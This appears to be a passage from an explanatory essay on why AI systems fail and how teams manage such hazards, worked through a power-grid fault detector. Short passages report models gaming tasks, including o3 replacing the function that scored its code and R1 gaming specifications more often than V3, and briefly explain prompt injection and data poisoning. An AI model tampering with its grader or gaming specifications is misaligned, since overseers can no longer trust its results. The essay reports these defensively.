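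Telling a model not to cheat isn't reliable either. METR found that general instructions like this made almost no difference to o3 on one task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success when they forbade the particular exploit or let the model decline the task, but this didn't eliminate the cheating. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach it to cheat less visibly, and suggests fixing the scoring function instead.

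### The data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training data, so a condition with few examples has little influence on the result. If only 400 of 40,000 street photographs were taken at night, a detector that failed on all 400 would lose only one percentage point of its average score. The sign of an unrepresentative sample is a gap in performance between groups or places.

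Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied this gap in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Models trained at community hospitals transferred badly to academic hospitals, although models trained at academic hospitals also worked at community ones. For patients aged 65 or older, going from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05. The AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

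For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07, but a second measure, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, fell by 0.26. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have thought the model had improved for these patients. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUROC by 0.04 at both types of hospital, though the gain at community hospitals varied a lot. Pedestrian detectors that find light-skinned people more reliably than dark-skinned people may be a similar case from another industry.

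*Wrong labels* in training data cause a model to learn wrong answers, especially when the mistakes are systematic. They also distort test scores. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, while a model that had learned the same mistakes could score 100%. When a model disagrees with a label and an independent expert agrees with the model, that is a sign the label is wrong.

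In malware detection, correct labels typically arrive after a significant delay, according to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), so a recent training set can contain malicious programs that analysts have not yet recognised. In software development, a faulty test can act as a wrong label. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models programming problems in which one test required an incorrect output. Many submitted code that passed the faulty test, although they could have declined the problem. The version with easy problems had one of the highest gaming rates of the eight settings.

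*Leakage* occurs when information from the test data gets into training. The model then scores well because its training data included the answers or something close to them. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays from 200 patients, five from each, and puts a random 80% of the images into the training set. For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other four images is in the training set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Almost every test patient therefore also appears in the training set, and the model can score well by recognising an old fracture or a pacemaker. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image would prevent this.

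The usual sign of leakage is a sharp drop in performance as soon as the system is used on new cases. To prevent leakage across time, Subasri and colleagues trained on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested on those from 2019 and 2020. Agents can create a similar problem during a test. In METR's programming contest task, o3 sometimes looked for solutions in the data that came with the problem. The solutions weren't there, but if they had been, a high score would have shown only that o3 could find them.

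### The model

Even with good data, a model can react strongly to tiny changes in its input, partly because small effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with each weight either +1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the score adds 10 to the total. An attacker would look for this kind of change. Random changes of the same size, like those from a noisy sensor, mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.1.

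A team has to decide which kind of input change it expects. Schnitzer and colleagues describe image classifiers that become inconsistent after changes too small for a person to see, which could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. For their power grid system, they worried about noisy measurements but thought a deliberate attack very unlikely because it would take so much effort. In both cases, two inputs with the same meaning produce different outputs, so developers can test for the problem by altering inputs slightly and counting how often the output changes.

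*Rare inputs* are a problem even when the data represent ordinary conditions well. If a situation occurs once in 10,000 images, a test set of 10,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. If the set contains one example and the model gets it wrong, the score falls by only 0.01 percentage points. More data helps with any rare case the team can name, but there will always be others. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore ask that systems behave in a controlled way in such cases. A car might slow down, for example, or a diagnostic program might give no answer. Johnson proposes that a military decision aid should detect when its output is uncertain, alert the operator and return to manual operation.

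This remedy depends on confidence that matches accuracy. Of the predictions a model makes with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Standard training can make a neural network overconfident, because it keeps rewarding higher probabilities for the correct labels even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Developers check for overconfidence by grouping predictions by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. Overconfidence is especially dangerous when a system relies on low confidence to trigger a fallback, because the fallback won't start.

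A model's confidence can also become less accurate over time. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million patients to estimate each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. For scores from 2016, the year of the training data, the average prediction was 3.7% and the actual rate was 3.8%. For scores from 2020, the average prediction was still 3.7% but the actual rate was 3.0%, so the model overestimated the risk by almost a quarter.

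### Change after release

A model learns from a fixed set of past examples, but the world keeps changing. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs, and *concept drift* is a change in the relation between an input and the correct output. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns programs that predict whether students will answer questions correctly, expresses the difference in terms of probabilities, where X is the input and Y is the correct output. Data drift, which the paper calls covariate shift, changes P(X) but not P(Y|X), and concept drift does the reverse.

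A hypothetical lender can illustrate both. It approves only applicants its model predicts will repay, so the model's error rate among borrowers is the share who default. At launch, 80% of borrowers are salaried and 20% are self-employed. The default rate is 5% for salaried borrowers and 20% for self-employed ones.

| Situation | Self-employed share | Their default rate | Calculation | Error rate |
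|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 20% | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% | 8% |
| Data drift | 50% | 20% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% | 12.5% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 35% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% | 11% |
| Both | 50% | 35% | 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% | 20% |

In the second row, the lender has attracted more self-employed customers, but each kind of customer is as reliable as before. In the third, the customers are the same mixture, but a recession has made self-employed people more likely to default. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives a formula that divides a loss of performance between the two:

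E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Here ℓ is the error, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the change. Z₀ and Z₁ are the expected errors for a given kind of applicant under the old and new relations. In the last row, the error rate rises by 12 percentage points. Data drift, the first term, accounts for 12.5 − 8 = 4.5 points, and concept drift, the second term, accounts for 0.5 × (35 − 20) = 7.5 points. Concept drift adds more here than the 3 points it adds in the third row because the lender now has more of the customers whom this drift affects.

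Data drift and concept drift need different repairs. After data drift, the old records are still correct, and the lender mainly needs more examples of self-employed borrowers. After concept drift, a model trained on the old records of self-employed borrowers learns a relation that no longer holds, so adding more of those records would make its predictions worse. Data drift is also easier to detect, because the lender can immediately compare this month's applicants with last year's, as Subasri and colleagues did with patients. The lender can detect concept drift only after learning who defaulted.

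*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) proposes a procedure for diagnosing why a real credit model has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. The analyst first checks whether a changed mix of customers explains the loss, then whether a change in the inputs does. The analyst attributes the remainder to the model's own deterioration, which the paper treats as concept drift. The weakness of this approach is that anything the first two checks miss also counts as concept drift.

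The veterans' score shows how hard the diagnosis can be in practice. Kolla and colleagues found that, among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who went into hospital or died fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, and false alarms rose by an estimated 18,288. The model was still about as good at finding patients with bad outcomes, since this group included about 48% of them in both years. But bad outcomes fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of all patients, so a group of the same size contained fewer of them and more false alarms. That drop accounts for nearly the whole change.

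Nineteen inputs had shifted noticeably, including telehealth use and hospital admissions. Yet when the researchers retrained the model without the inputs they associated with drift, the decline was no smaller. The average prediction had also stayed at 3.7% while bad outcomes became rarer. If only the inputs had changed, the average prediction of a model that was right for each kind of patient would have fallen too. So the relation between inputs and outcomes had probably changed as well, perhaps because the pandemic altered who went into hospital. The researchers found no significant drift before 2019.

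Malware detectors can degrade much faster. In a test from *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android programs from many years, a detector missed 1.47% of the malware from its training period and 64.10% of the malware in the latest group of samples. Its F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell from 97.49% to 47.24%. On an older collection, the F1 score of the same type of detector fell only from 85.95% to 68.20%, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. *LAMDA* calls this concept drift, using the term broadly for any growing difference between training data and later data. By the narrower definitions, much of this difference is probably data drift, because a program that steals passwords is malicious in any year but its code may look new.

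A system that depends on *a model that another company updates* can also change while the world stays the same. Suppose a retailer builds a customer service assistant on a general-purpose model, adjusts the instructions until the answers are good, and tests the result. The supplier then replaces the model. The same questions now produce different answers, so the retailer's earlier tests no longer show how the assistant behaves. NIST says that pre-trained models can increase statistical uncertainty and that changes during training may fundamentally alter performance.

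Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that DeepSeek's R1 gamed specifications 56% more often than V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek trained it. A company that moved from V3 to R1 for better reasoning would also have acquired this behaviour, in its sales software as much as in its code. The sign of this cause is a change in behaviour that coincides with a new version. Companies can keep using a fixed version while the supplier allows it, and repeat their own tests before they switch.

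### Use by people

*Too much automation* leaves nobody able to stop a mistake before it does harm. The acceptable amount depends on the task. NIST gives video compression as an example of a task that may need no human oversight. In Schnitzer and colleagues' power grid project, the network only raises an alarm and a person decides what to do. Adding a person helps only if that person can recognise a wrong output and has the time and authority to reject it.

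*Over-reliance*, also called automation bias, weakens this check. Someone who repeatedly gets good advice from a system learns to trust it, checks less carefully and then accepts a mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The sign of over-reliance is that people agree with the system almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

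*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

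The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that showing them the system's reasons doesn't consistently help and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

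Doctors may copy an AI's answers less in real use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. The researchers could tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors had not simply copied the assessments. But the trial did not include deliberate mistakes, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught. The mammogram experiment did include them, but in 30% of the later cases, a rate that a hospital would probably not tolerate in a real product.

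Aviation researchers described automation bias before doctors did, and Johnson lists over-trust among the ways a military decision aid can fail. She also lists the opposite, operators who ignore the system. Constant warnings meant to reduce over-trust may cause this second problem, because people stop reading warnings that are usually unnecessary. NIST suggests collecting data on how often people overrule a system and why, which would help a team notice either problem.

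*Unclear handover* leaves a gap in control between the system and the person. A car may return control when it meets something unfamiliar. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs five seconds to look up and understand the road will travel almost 140 metres in that time. In a test, the sign would be a period in which neither the car nor the driver is steering properly.

Handover problems occur between organisations too. A supplier may assume that the hospital monitors for drift, while the hospital assumes that the supplier does. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is an interview study of this kind of gap. Its participants commonly reported drift, including a model that worked well for one group of patients and failed for others. The preventive measure is to give a named person the duty to monitor the system and the power to withdraw it.

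### Attacks and excessive permissions

*Data poisoning* occurs when an attacker adds malicious examples to a model's training data. The model learns from them as it does from any others, and may behave normally except in the circumstances the attacker chose. Ordinary tests can easily miss the problem because they are unlikely to include those circumstances. The risk is higher for teams that collect data from sources anyone can edit. Teams that record where each part of their data came from can more easily keep out untrustworthy material or remove it later.

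*Hostile instructions*, or prompt injection, can reach a language model through the material it reads after release. The model receives both its user's request and the contents of an email or web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions. Someone who controls the page can therefore include text that redirects the model. The sign is that the model takes an action the user's request doesn't explain, soon after reading outside material. Developers can filter such text or train models to disregard it, but a filter may miss new wording, so it is also important to limit what a misdirected model can do.

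*Excessive permissions* make a mistake or an attack more serious, though they don't cause the mistake. An assistant that only has to find a convenient flight, for example, doesn't need the power to delete emails. In METR's tests, o3 needed to write code to solve the programming tasks, but it could also replace the function that scored the code, and in some runs it did. Running the scoring program on a separate machine would have prevented this particular exploit, whatever o3 had learned in training. A team can look for excessive permissions before anything goes wrong by comparing the permissions an agent has with those it used in a month of normal work.

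### Which causes are new

Some of these causes would be familiar to an engineer who had never worked with AI. An appendix to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software, including unrepresentative or outdated data, drift and pre-trained models, but doesn't separate the new risks from the increased ones. The following division is approximate, since almost every cause resembles one that predates AI.

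| Cause | Where it belongs | Older relative |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate operational design domain | ordinary engineering | incomplete requirements |
| Proxy target | ordinary management, made worse by training | sales targets that reward the wrong thing |
| Reward hacking | learned systems | employees who manipulate their targets |
| Unrepresentative data, wrong labels, leakage | learned systems | errors in statistical surveys |
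| Sensitivity to small changes, failure on rare inputs, misplaced confidence | mostly learned systems | untested parts of a program |
| Data drift and concept drift | mostly learned systems | rules that go out of date |
| Updates to a shared model | ordinary software | a changed software library |
| Too much automation, over-reliance, unclear handover | ordinary organisation | autopilots |
| Data poisoning | learned systems | tampering with records |
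| Hostile instructions in text | language models | commands hidden in a web form |
| Excessive permissions | ordinary security | staff accounts with too much access |

Ordinary causes have established remedies. A company that already controls access to its databases can apply the same rules to an agent, and one that tests every new software library can also test every new model. Addressing causes specific to learned systems usually requires people who understand the data and how the model learned from it.

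A failure can involve both kinds. At one of the Toronto hospitals, the frequency of two blood tests changed, one used to diagnose heart failure and the other blood clots. Hospitals change how often they order a test for many ordinary reasons. But the mortality model had learned from the old pattern, and its AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. An engineer looking only for software defects would have found none, and the staff who ordered the tests had no obvious reason to tell whoever maintained the model.

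## Applying the list to one system

A cause list covers AI systems in general, so a team that uses one has to decide which entries apply to its own system, how much of each problem it can tolerate and what to do when there is too much. Schnitzer and colleagues call their procedure for this AI Hazard Management. They adapted it from ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management in any field, and it has three steps: identify the relevant causes, assess them and treat them. They say little about how to describe the system or how a cause leads to a particular hazard, so the longer version below adds a step for each:

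1. Describe the system, its role and its setting.
2. Filter the list by life-cycle stage, then by relevance.
3. Link each remaining cause to a hazard and a harm.
4. Choose a measure and an acceptance limit, and take the measurement.
5. Treat any cause that exceeds its limit.
6. Measure again, including anything the treatment could have made worse.
7. Record every decision, including decisions to leave an entry out.

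The team repeats the procedure at every stage of the life cycle so that it catches each cause as early as possible.

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the procedure with their power grid project, which uses a neural network to detect high-impedance ground faults. These faults can start fires. They occur when a live power line touches something that conducts poorly, such as a tree or dry grass. According to *Identification of High Impedance Faults Utilizing Recurrence Plots* (2025), little current flows to the ground, so the fault resembles a normal disturbance and conventional protection can miss it. *Recursive-ARX for Grid-Edge Fault Detection* (2025) notes that these faults are also hard to tell apart from a large rise in demand.

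The project is a useful illustration of the procedure but weak evidence that it works. Schnitzer and colleagues simulated the procedure by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours. They describe what happened with four of the 24 entries: discriminatory data bias, lack of robustness, transparency to users and data drift. They report no acceptance limits or test results, so their conclusion that the case showed the framework's effectiveness goes too far. The interviews suggest that people who know a system can answer the questions, but nobody measured whether the detector became safer.

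### The system and its role

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, suggests settling four things before development: who is responsible for the system, who will use it and how, which rules govern it, and what physical form it takes. For the grid detector, the answers might be a power company, its control room engineers, the rules on disconnecting customers, and a program connected to sensors on the lines.

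Yu and colleagues then sort AI components by role. A *supporting* component does something unrelated to the vehicle's journey, such as recommending entertainment. A *functional* component helps with the journey but not directly with safety, for example by predicting traffic. It can still create danger indirectly, such as by leaving a vehicle stranded. A *safety-critical* component performs a task that safety directly depends on, such as detecting obstacles.

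Predicting when a part needs maintenance can be a functional or safety-critical task, depending on the part. Suppose a model overlooks one worn part in 20 because its training data contained few examples of wear. Missing a worn cabin fan may leave passengers with a stuffy journey, while missing a worn brake pad may cause a crash. Yu and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity. With invented severities of 1 for a failed fan and 1,000 for a failed brake, the risks are 0.05 and 50, although the cause and its probability are the same.

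A team can lower the risk without improving the model. It can make failures less likely by using the system in a simpler setting, such as highways instead of city streets, or less severe by giving the AI less responsibility. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the second option is often impractical when the system is meant to act on its own.

In the power grid project, the detector only alerts a person. This makes a false alarm less serious, because an engineer can check the line before cutting off anyone's power. It doesn't help with missed faults, because they trigger no alarm for the engineer to check.

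### Filtering the list

The first filter removes entries that do not belong to the current stage of the life cycle. Schnitzer and colleagues tag 7 entries for scoping, 11 for data collection and preparation, 9 for modelling, 6 for evaluation and deployment, and 7 for monitoring and maintenance. This gives 40 checks in total, with some entries checked at several stages.

This filter can hide a cause until it is no longer easy to prevent. Schnitzer and colleagues tagged data drift only with the last stage, so a team that followed the tags strictly would not consider it until the system was in use. Yet in the power grid project, the same researchers recommend preparing for foreseeable drift during development. It would be safer for a team to read the whole list once at the start and then use the tags to schedule detailed checks.

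For the second filter, domain experts and data scientists decide which of the remaining entries matter for this system. Some exclusions are easy, such as leaving out the entry on problems with synthetic data when the team uses none. Other exclusions depend on the technique or the setting, and the team has to justify each decision in writing.

The entry on discriminatory data bias did not pass this filter in the power grid project. The detector's only inputs were voltages and currents, so Schnitzer and colleagues ruled out any effect of discriminatory bias. They recorded this reason and did no further work on the entry.

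This exclusion is plausible but may have come too early. Discussing drift, Schnitzer and colleagues say that the detector may perform better in some locations than in others. If its developers collected most of their recordings in cities, it might find 95% of faults there but only 80% in the countryside (invented figures). Rural residents would then face a greater risk of fire, even though the data contain nothing about them. Before striking out the entry, the team should also have asked who would be harmed by the detector's mistakes and compared its performance across districts.

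The entry on robustness needed more care because it covers both deliberate attacks and ordinary disturbances. The team expected noisy measurements but not attacks, so it kept only the part on disturbances. In their later work on a driverless train, Schnitzer and colleagues also excluded attacks, and they required a team with expertise in safety, AI and the field of use to approve the written argument for the exclusion.

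### From cause to hazard

The next step is to work out how each cause on the filtered list could lead to a hazard. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes four *hazard contribution modes*, which are ways the output of a machine-learning component can put the wider system into a hazardous state. The modes differ in whether the component performs as its developers had reason to expect from their tests, and whether its output is accurate. An accurate output is close to a reference value, such as the correct label for an image or, in reinforcement learning, the action with the highest reward.

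Smith and colleagues took their examples from cars and aircraft, but the same modes could apply to the grid detector:

| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues | Possible example for the grid detector |
|---|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car accurately measures its distance from an old lane marking that no longer applies. | The detector correctly reports a fault, and the operator cuts off a line that supplies a hospital. |
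| Expected with error | Sensor errors make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is. | Ordinary measurement noise hides a weak fault. |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, the best action by its training, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right. | In a storm, the detector correctly reports so many faults that the operator can't tell which are urgent. |
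| Unexpected with error | A car misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. | New solar installations change the currents on a line, and the detector misses a fault. |

The modes in which the component is accurate are easy to overlook because the component has done what its developers trained it to do. A team that looked only for malfunctions would miss the danger these modes pose to the hospital.

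The modes with error require more calculation, because not every error is dangerous. Smith and colleagues use three limits: a bound within which an output counts as accurate, a requirement that sets the largest acceptable error, and a safety threshold that depends on the wider system. As an invented example, suppose a car's lane-keeping software estimates the distance from the side of the car to the lane boundary. Estimates within 5 cm count as accurate, and the requirement allows errors of up to 20 cm. The car aims to stay 30 cm from the boundary and its steering can wander by 18 cm, so it may cross the boundary if the software overestimates the distance by more than 12 cm.

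| Overestimate | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 cm | no | yes | yes |
| 15 cm | no | yes | no |
| 25 cm | no | no | no |

If the developers knew about errors of this size from their tests, the last two rows are examples of the "expected with error" mode. The 15 cm error is more troubling than the 25 cm one, because the software passes its test but the car still leaves its lane. The developers set the requirement without working out how much error the car could tolerate. On a narrower road, where the car can keep only 20 cm from the boundary, the safety threshold falls to 2 cm, so even the accurate estimate in the first row is hazardous.

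The team can now write down the whole chain. The cause is that the developers did not allow for errors from the sensors and their placement. As a result, the software overestimates the distance. The hazard is that the car leaves its lane, and the harm is a collision with a car in the next lane.

The mode can also help a team choose a treatment. Smith and colleagues think that prevention, such as adding known dangerous conditions to the training data, may be enough for the expected modes. Treating the unexpected modes depends more on measures that work during use, such as a monitor that detects unsafe outputs or a second system built differently. They hypothesise that two likely reasons for unexpected behaviour are inadequate testing and data that differ from the training data.

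Smith and colleagues illustrated the modes with examples but did not test them on a real system. They also left out interactions between components. They describe the scheme as a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim it is complete. The scheme helps a team explain how a cause on the list could lead to a hazard, but the team still needs to know the system well enough to work out the steps in between.

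### Choosing a measure and a limit

Schnitzer and colleagues propose assessing the effect of noise on the grid detector by making altered copies of the recordings, mainly through simulation. The team would then compare the detector's performance on the altered and original recordings. The acceptance limit is the largest drop in performance that the team will tolerate, and it has to depend on the consequences of errors. A missed diagnosis may be much worse than a missed job applicant, so an error rate that is acceptable in a hiring system could be unacceptable in a diagnostic one. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore want domain experts, data scientists and business representatives to set the limits together.

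For the driverless train, they divided robustness into six conditions: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or damage on the camera, bad weather, partly hidden objects, and geometric changes to the image. Each condition has its own limit:

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i

Here Dᵢ is a set of images representing condition i, PI is the model's average score on them, and vᵢ is the limit for that score. Each condition has its own limit so that a good overall average can't hide a bad result in one condition. The team sets each limit according to how likely and how serious the condition is, and also searches for conditions missing from the list.

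The choice of measure can matter as much as the limit. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich et al., 2026) compared three machine-learning detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a high-voltage line. All three had a nearly perfect AUROC, above 0.999, so a team that required only an AUROC of at least 0.99 would have accepted them all. The researchers then set each detector to raise false alarms in at most about 0.1% of the 20-millisecond stretches of data without a fault. At that setting, the best detector missed 0.007% of the stretches in which a fault was well under way, and the worst missed 1.99%, about 280 times as many.

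The false alarm rate also depended heavily on whether it was measured per stretch or per recording. After a fault had ended, the three detectors raised false alarms in only 0.12% to 0.16% of stretches. But each simulated fault produced hundreds of overlapping stretches, so 11% to 17% of recordings contained at least one false alarm after the fault. The rate per recording would matter much more to an engineer who has to respond to alarms.

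These results don't indicate how well the detector in Schnitzer and colleagues' project works, because Oelhaf and colleagues simulated faults with a resistance of at most 10 ohms, which are not high-impedance faults. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) found that most of the fault detection studies it covered also relied on simulated data, which is a wider limitation in this field.

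Some causes have no obvious numerical measure. Schnitzer and colleagues considered transparency relevant to the grid detector because people can't follow how a neural network reaches its output, and a wrong decision could shut down the grid. They decided that a general numerical measure of transparency was not practical, so they considered what the users, who are experts on power grids, would need to know. The resulting treatment was a dashboard that reports each detected fault and shows the data that triggered the alarm.

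Schnitzer and colleagues do not describe a test of whether the dashboard is useful. A team that ticked off the entry now would know only that the dashboard exists. The team could instead show engineers 50 past alarms, 15 of them false, and count how many false alarms they reject with and without the dashboard. It might require engineers using the dashboard to reject at least 12 of the 15. Such a test would be worthwhile because studies of over-reliance have found that showing people a system's reasons doesn't consistently help them notice its mistakes.

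For procedural causes, the measure can be a review. In the train project, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that a system should pass the check for poor model design choices only if the developers have justified their choices in writing and at least *n* independent experts have approved the reasons. The team chooses *n* according to how dangerous a mistake would be. A review is less precise than a measurement, but unlike ticking a box, it is a test that the system can fail.

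### Treating a cause and measuring again

Drift is relevant to the grid detector because grids differ in size and location, and because temperature, humidity and climate affect the measurements. A grid's layout also changes, for reasons that include switching, reconfiguration and equipment failures (*Generalization of Graph Neural Network Models for Distribution Grid Fault Detection*, 2025). Schnitzer and colleagues propose retraining the model with local data before using it on a new grid, then regularly comparing new measurements with the training data. A significant difference would prompt countermeasures such as further retraining. They do not specify how often to compare the data or how large a difference is significant.

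Comparing the inputs can warn a team of drift but doesn't show how many faults the detector is missing. An example with invented numbers shows how a team could set a limit and act on it. A power company has 40 high-impedance faults a year, and its detector finds 95% of them at launch, so it misses 2. One missed fault in 20 starts a fire. The company will tolerate an average of 0.15 of these fires a year, or about one every seven years, so the detector can miss at most 3 faults a year (3 × 1/20 = 0.15), which means it must find at least 92.5% of them. Engineers must visit the line after every alarm, so the company also limits false alarms to 60 a year.

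Over the next few years, new equipment changes the currents on the grid, and the detection rate falls to 85%. The detector now misses 6 faults a year, which cause an average of 0.3 fires. The team tries two treatments. The first lowers the alarm threshold so that weaker signals trigger an alarm, and the second retrains the model with recent recordings and keeps the original threshold.

| Version | Detection rate | Missed faults a year | False alarms a year | Within both limits? |
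|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 95% | 2 | 30 | yes |
| After drift | 85% | 6 | 30 | no |
| Lower threshold | 95% | 2 | 120 | no |
| Retrained model | 94% | 2.4 | 45 | yes |

Lowering the threshold brings missed faults back to the original level but quadruples the false alarms. If the team measured only missed faults, it would choose this treatment because it is cheaper than retraining and detects slightly more faults.

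The false alarms could cancel out most of the benefit. With the lower threshold, only 38 of the 158 alarms each year are real. Suppose the engineers become used to false alarms and dismiss one real alarm in ten. They then act on about 34 of the 40 faults and leave almost 6 unattended, nearly as many as before the treatment. The team has fixed drift but worsened another cause on the list, people ignoring the system. The team would miss this if it assessed each entry separately.

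Oelhaf and colleagues observed a similar trade-off in their simulations. They lowered their best detector's false alarm limit from 0.1% to 0.001% of the stretches without a fault. The share of recordings with a false alarm after the fault fell from 11.3% to 0.2%, but the share of fault stretches that the detector missed rose from 0.007% to about 1.6%. Neither setting is right for every grid, so the company has to decide how many unnecessary shutdowns it would accept to avoid one missed fault.

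Treatments can also interact through the model itself. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that retraining the grid detector on altered data may make it less sensitive to noise but less accurate overall. They recommend measuring both noise sensitivity and accuracy again after retraining. If the first treatment reduces accuracy too much, the team can look for another.

The team might not think to measure some other side effects. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences against one machine-learning risk affect others. For example, developers can train a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder for attackers to fool. This method, called adversarial training, can also make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Making an X-ray program more robust could therefore reduce patients' privacy.

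Duddu and colleagues conjecture that many of these interactions arise because defences change how closely a model fits its training data or how much it memorises individual records. If they are right, a team could predict some side effects by checking whether a treatment increases memorisation. *Amulet* (2025), which presents software for testing such interactions, notes that adversarial training can make a model less fair, and that defences may become less effective when combined. The evidence is better for particular interactions than for a general rule, so a team still has to test its own combination of treatments.

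No team can repeat every test after every change, so it helps to choose the tests in advance. For each treatment, the team can list the measure the treatment should improve, the measures it could plausibly worsen, and the worst acceptable result for each. In the invented example, the team would check false alarms after lowering the threshold, and performance on older types of equipment after retraining with recent data.

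The second measurement should use data that was not used to choose the treatment. Oelhaf and colleagues set their alarm thresholds on one group of recordings and tested them on another. The false alarm rate on the new recordings exceeded the intended limit in 17 of 60 tests, reaching up to 1.9 times that limit, although the average for each detector was within it. A threshold that barely meets the limit on one group of recordings may easily fail to meet it on another.

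The number of test cases matters too. If the power company's 94% detection rate comes from 188 successes in 200 test faults, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points, so the true rate could well be below the limit of 92.5%. With the same rate on 1,000 test faults, the margin would be about 1.5 points, just small enough to support a pass. At 40 real faults a year, collecting 1,000 would take 25 years, so the company will probably need to stage or simulate faults and then check that they resemble real ones.

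Waiting for missed faults to accumulate would also be a poor way to notice drift. At a detection rate of 85%, the detector would still have about a 13% chance of missing no more than 3 of the year's 40 faults and appearing to be within the limit. And the company will learn about a missed fault only if someone finds the damaged line another way. These are good reasons to compare the inputs regularly as well, even though the comparison can't show the detection rate.

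### Recording the decisions

Schnitzer and colleagues want a team to record every action and the reason for every decision, so that an auditor can follow what happened. If the team writes only "not applicable" beside an excluded hazard, nobody has a reason to reconsider it. A better record for the grid detector might read: "We excluded deliberate attacks because the sensors use a private network. We will reconsider this if the company connects them to the internet." A difference in detection rates between districts would be a reason to reopen the entry for discriminatory bias.

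For each remaining entry, the team should record the measure, the limit, the date it set the limit, the data, each result and the version of the model. Without that date, a team whose detector found 90% of faults could lower the limit from 92.5% to 90% and report a pass. A team may have legitimate reasons to change a limit, such as new evidence about how often missed faults start fires, but it should record those too.

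The procedure ends when every cause is within its limit or the team concludes that this is impossible. In the second case, Schnitzer and colleagues say the developer must be told and the project needs additional safeguards. For example, a power company might inspect its lines more often in hot, dry weather or keep the detector out of areas where its detection rate is too low.

A complete record still doesn't give the probability of harm, as Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge in their work on the train. The power company could estimate the number of fires from the number of missed faults only because it had a separate estimate that one missed fault in 20 starts a fire. If the true figure were one in 5, the retrained detector would pass the same test but allow almost one fire every two years.

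## When several systems share one cause

A team can check every component of a system against a cause list and still overlook that two of them would fail together. Suppose the car's developers respond to the missed pedestrians by adding a second detector, built by another group but trained on the same street photographs. The team might now write scenarios in which the first detector misses the woman in the dark coat but the second registers her, so every scenario seems to have a backup. On a cause list, the shortage of night images applies to both detectors, so the team can see that both may miss the same people.

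A *common-cause failure* occurs when several components or systems fail for the same reason. In the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because they were too similar, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). NASA's reviewers found the same weakness in spacecraft whose redundant units run identical software. AI systems can also share training data, a supplier or a base model (a general model that developers adapt for particular products).

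### The beta-factor model

The *beta-factor model* is the simplest way to calculate the effect. Suppose each of two components fails with probability Q, and a share β of its failures comes from a cause that disables both.

1. The common cause disables both components with probability βQ.
2. Each component fails for its own reasons with probability (1−β)Q. These failures are independent, so both components fail this way with probability ((1−β)Q)².
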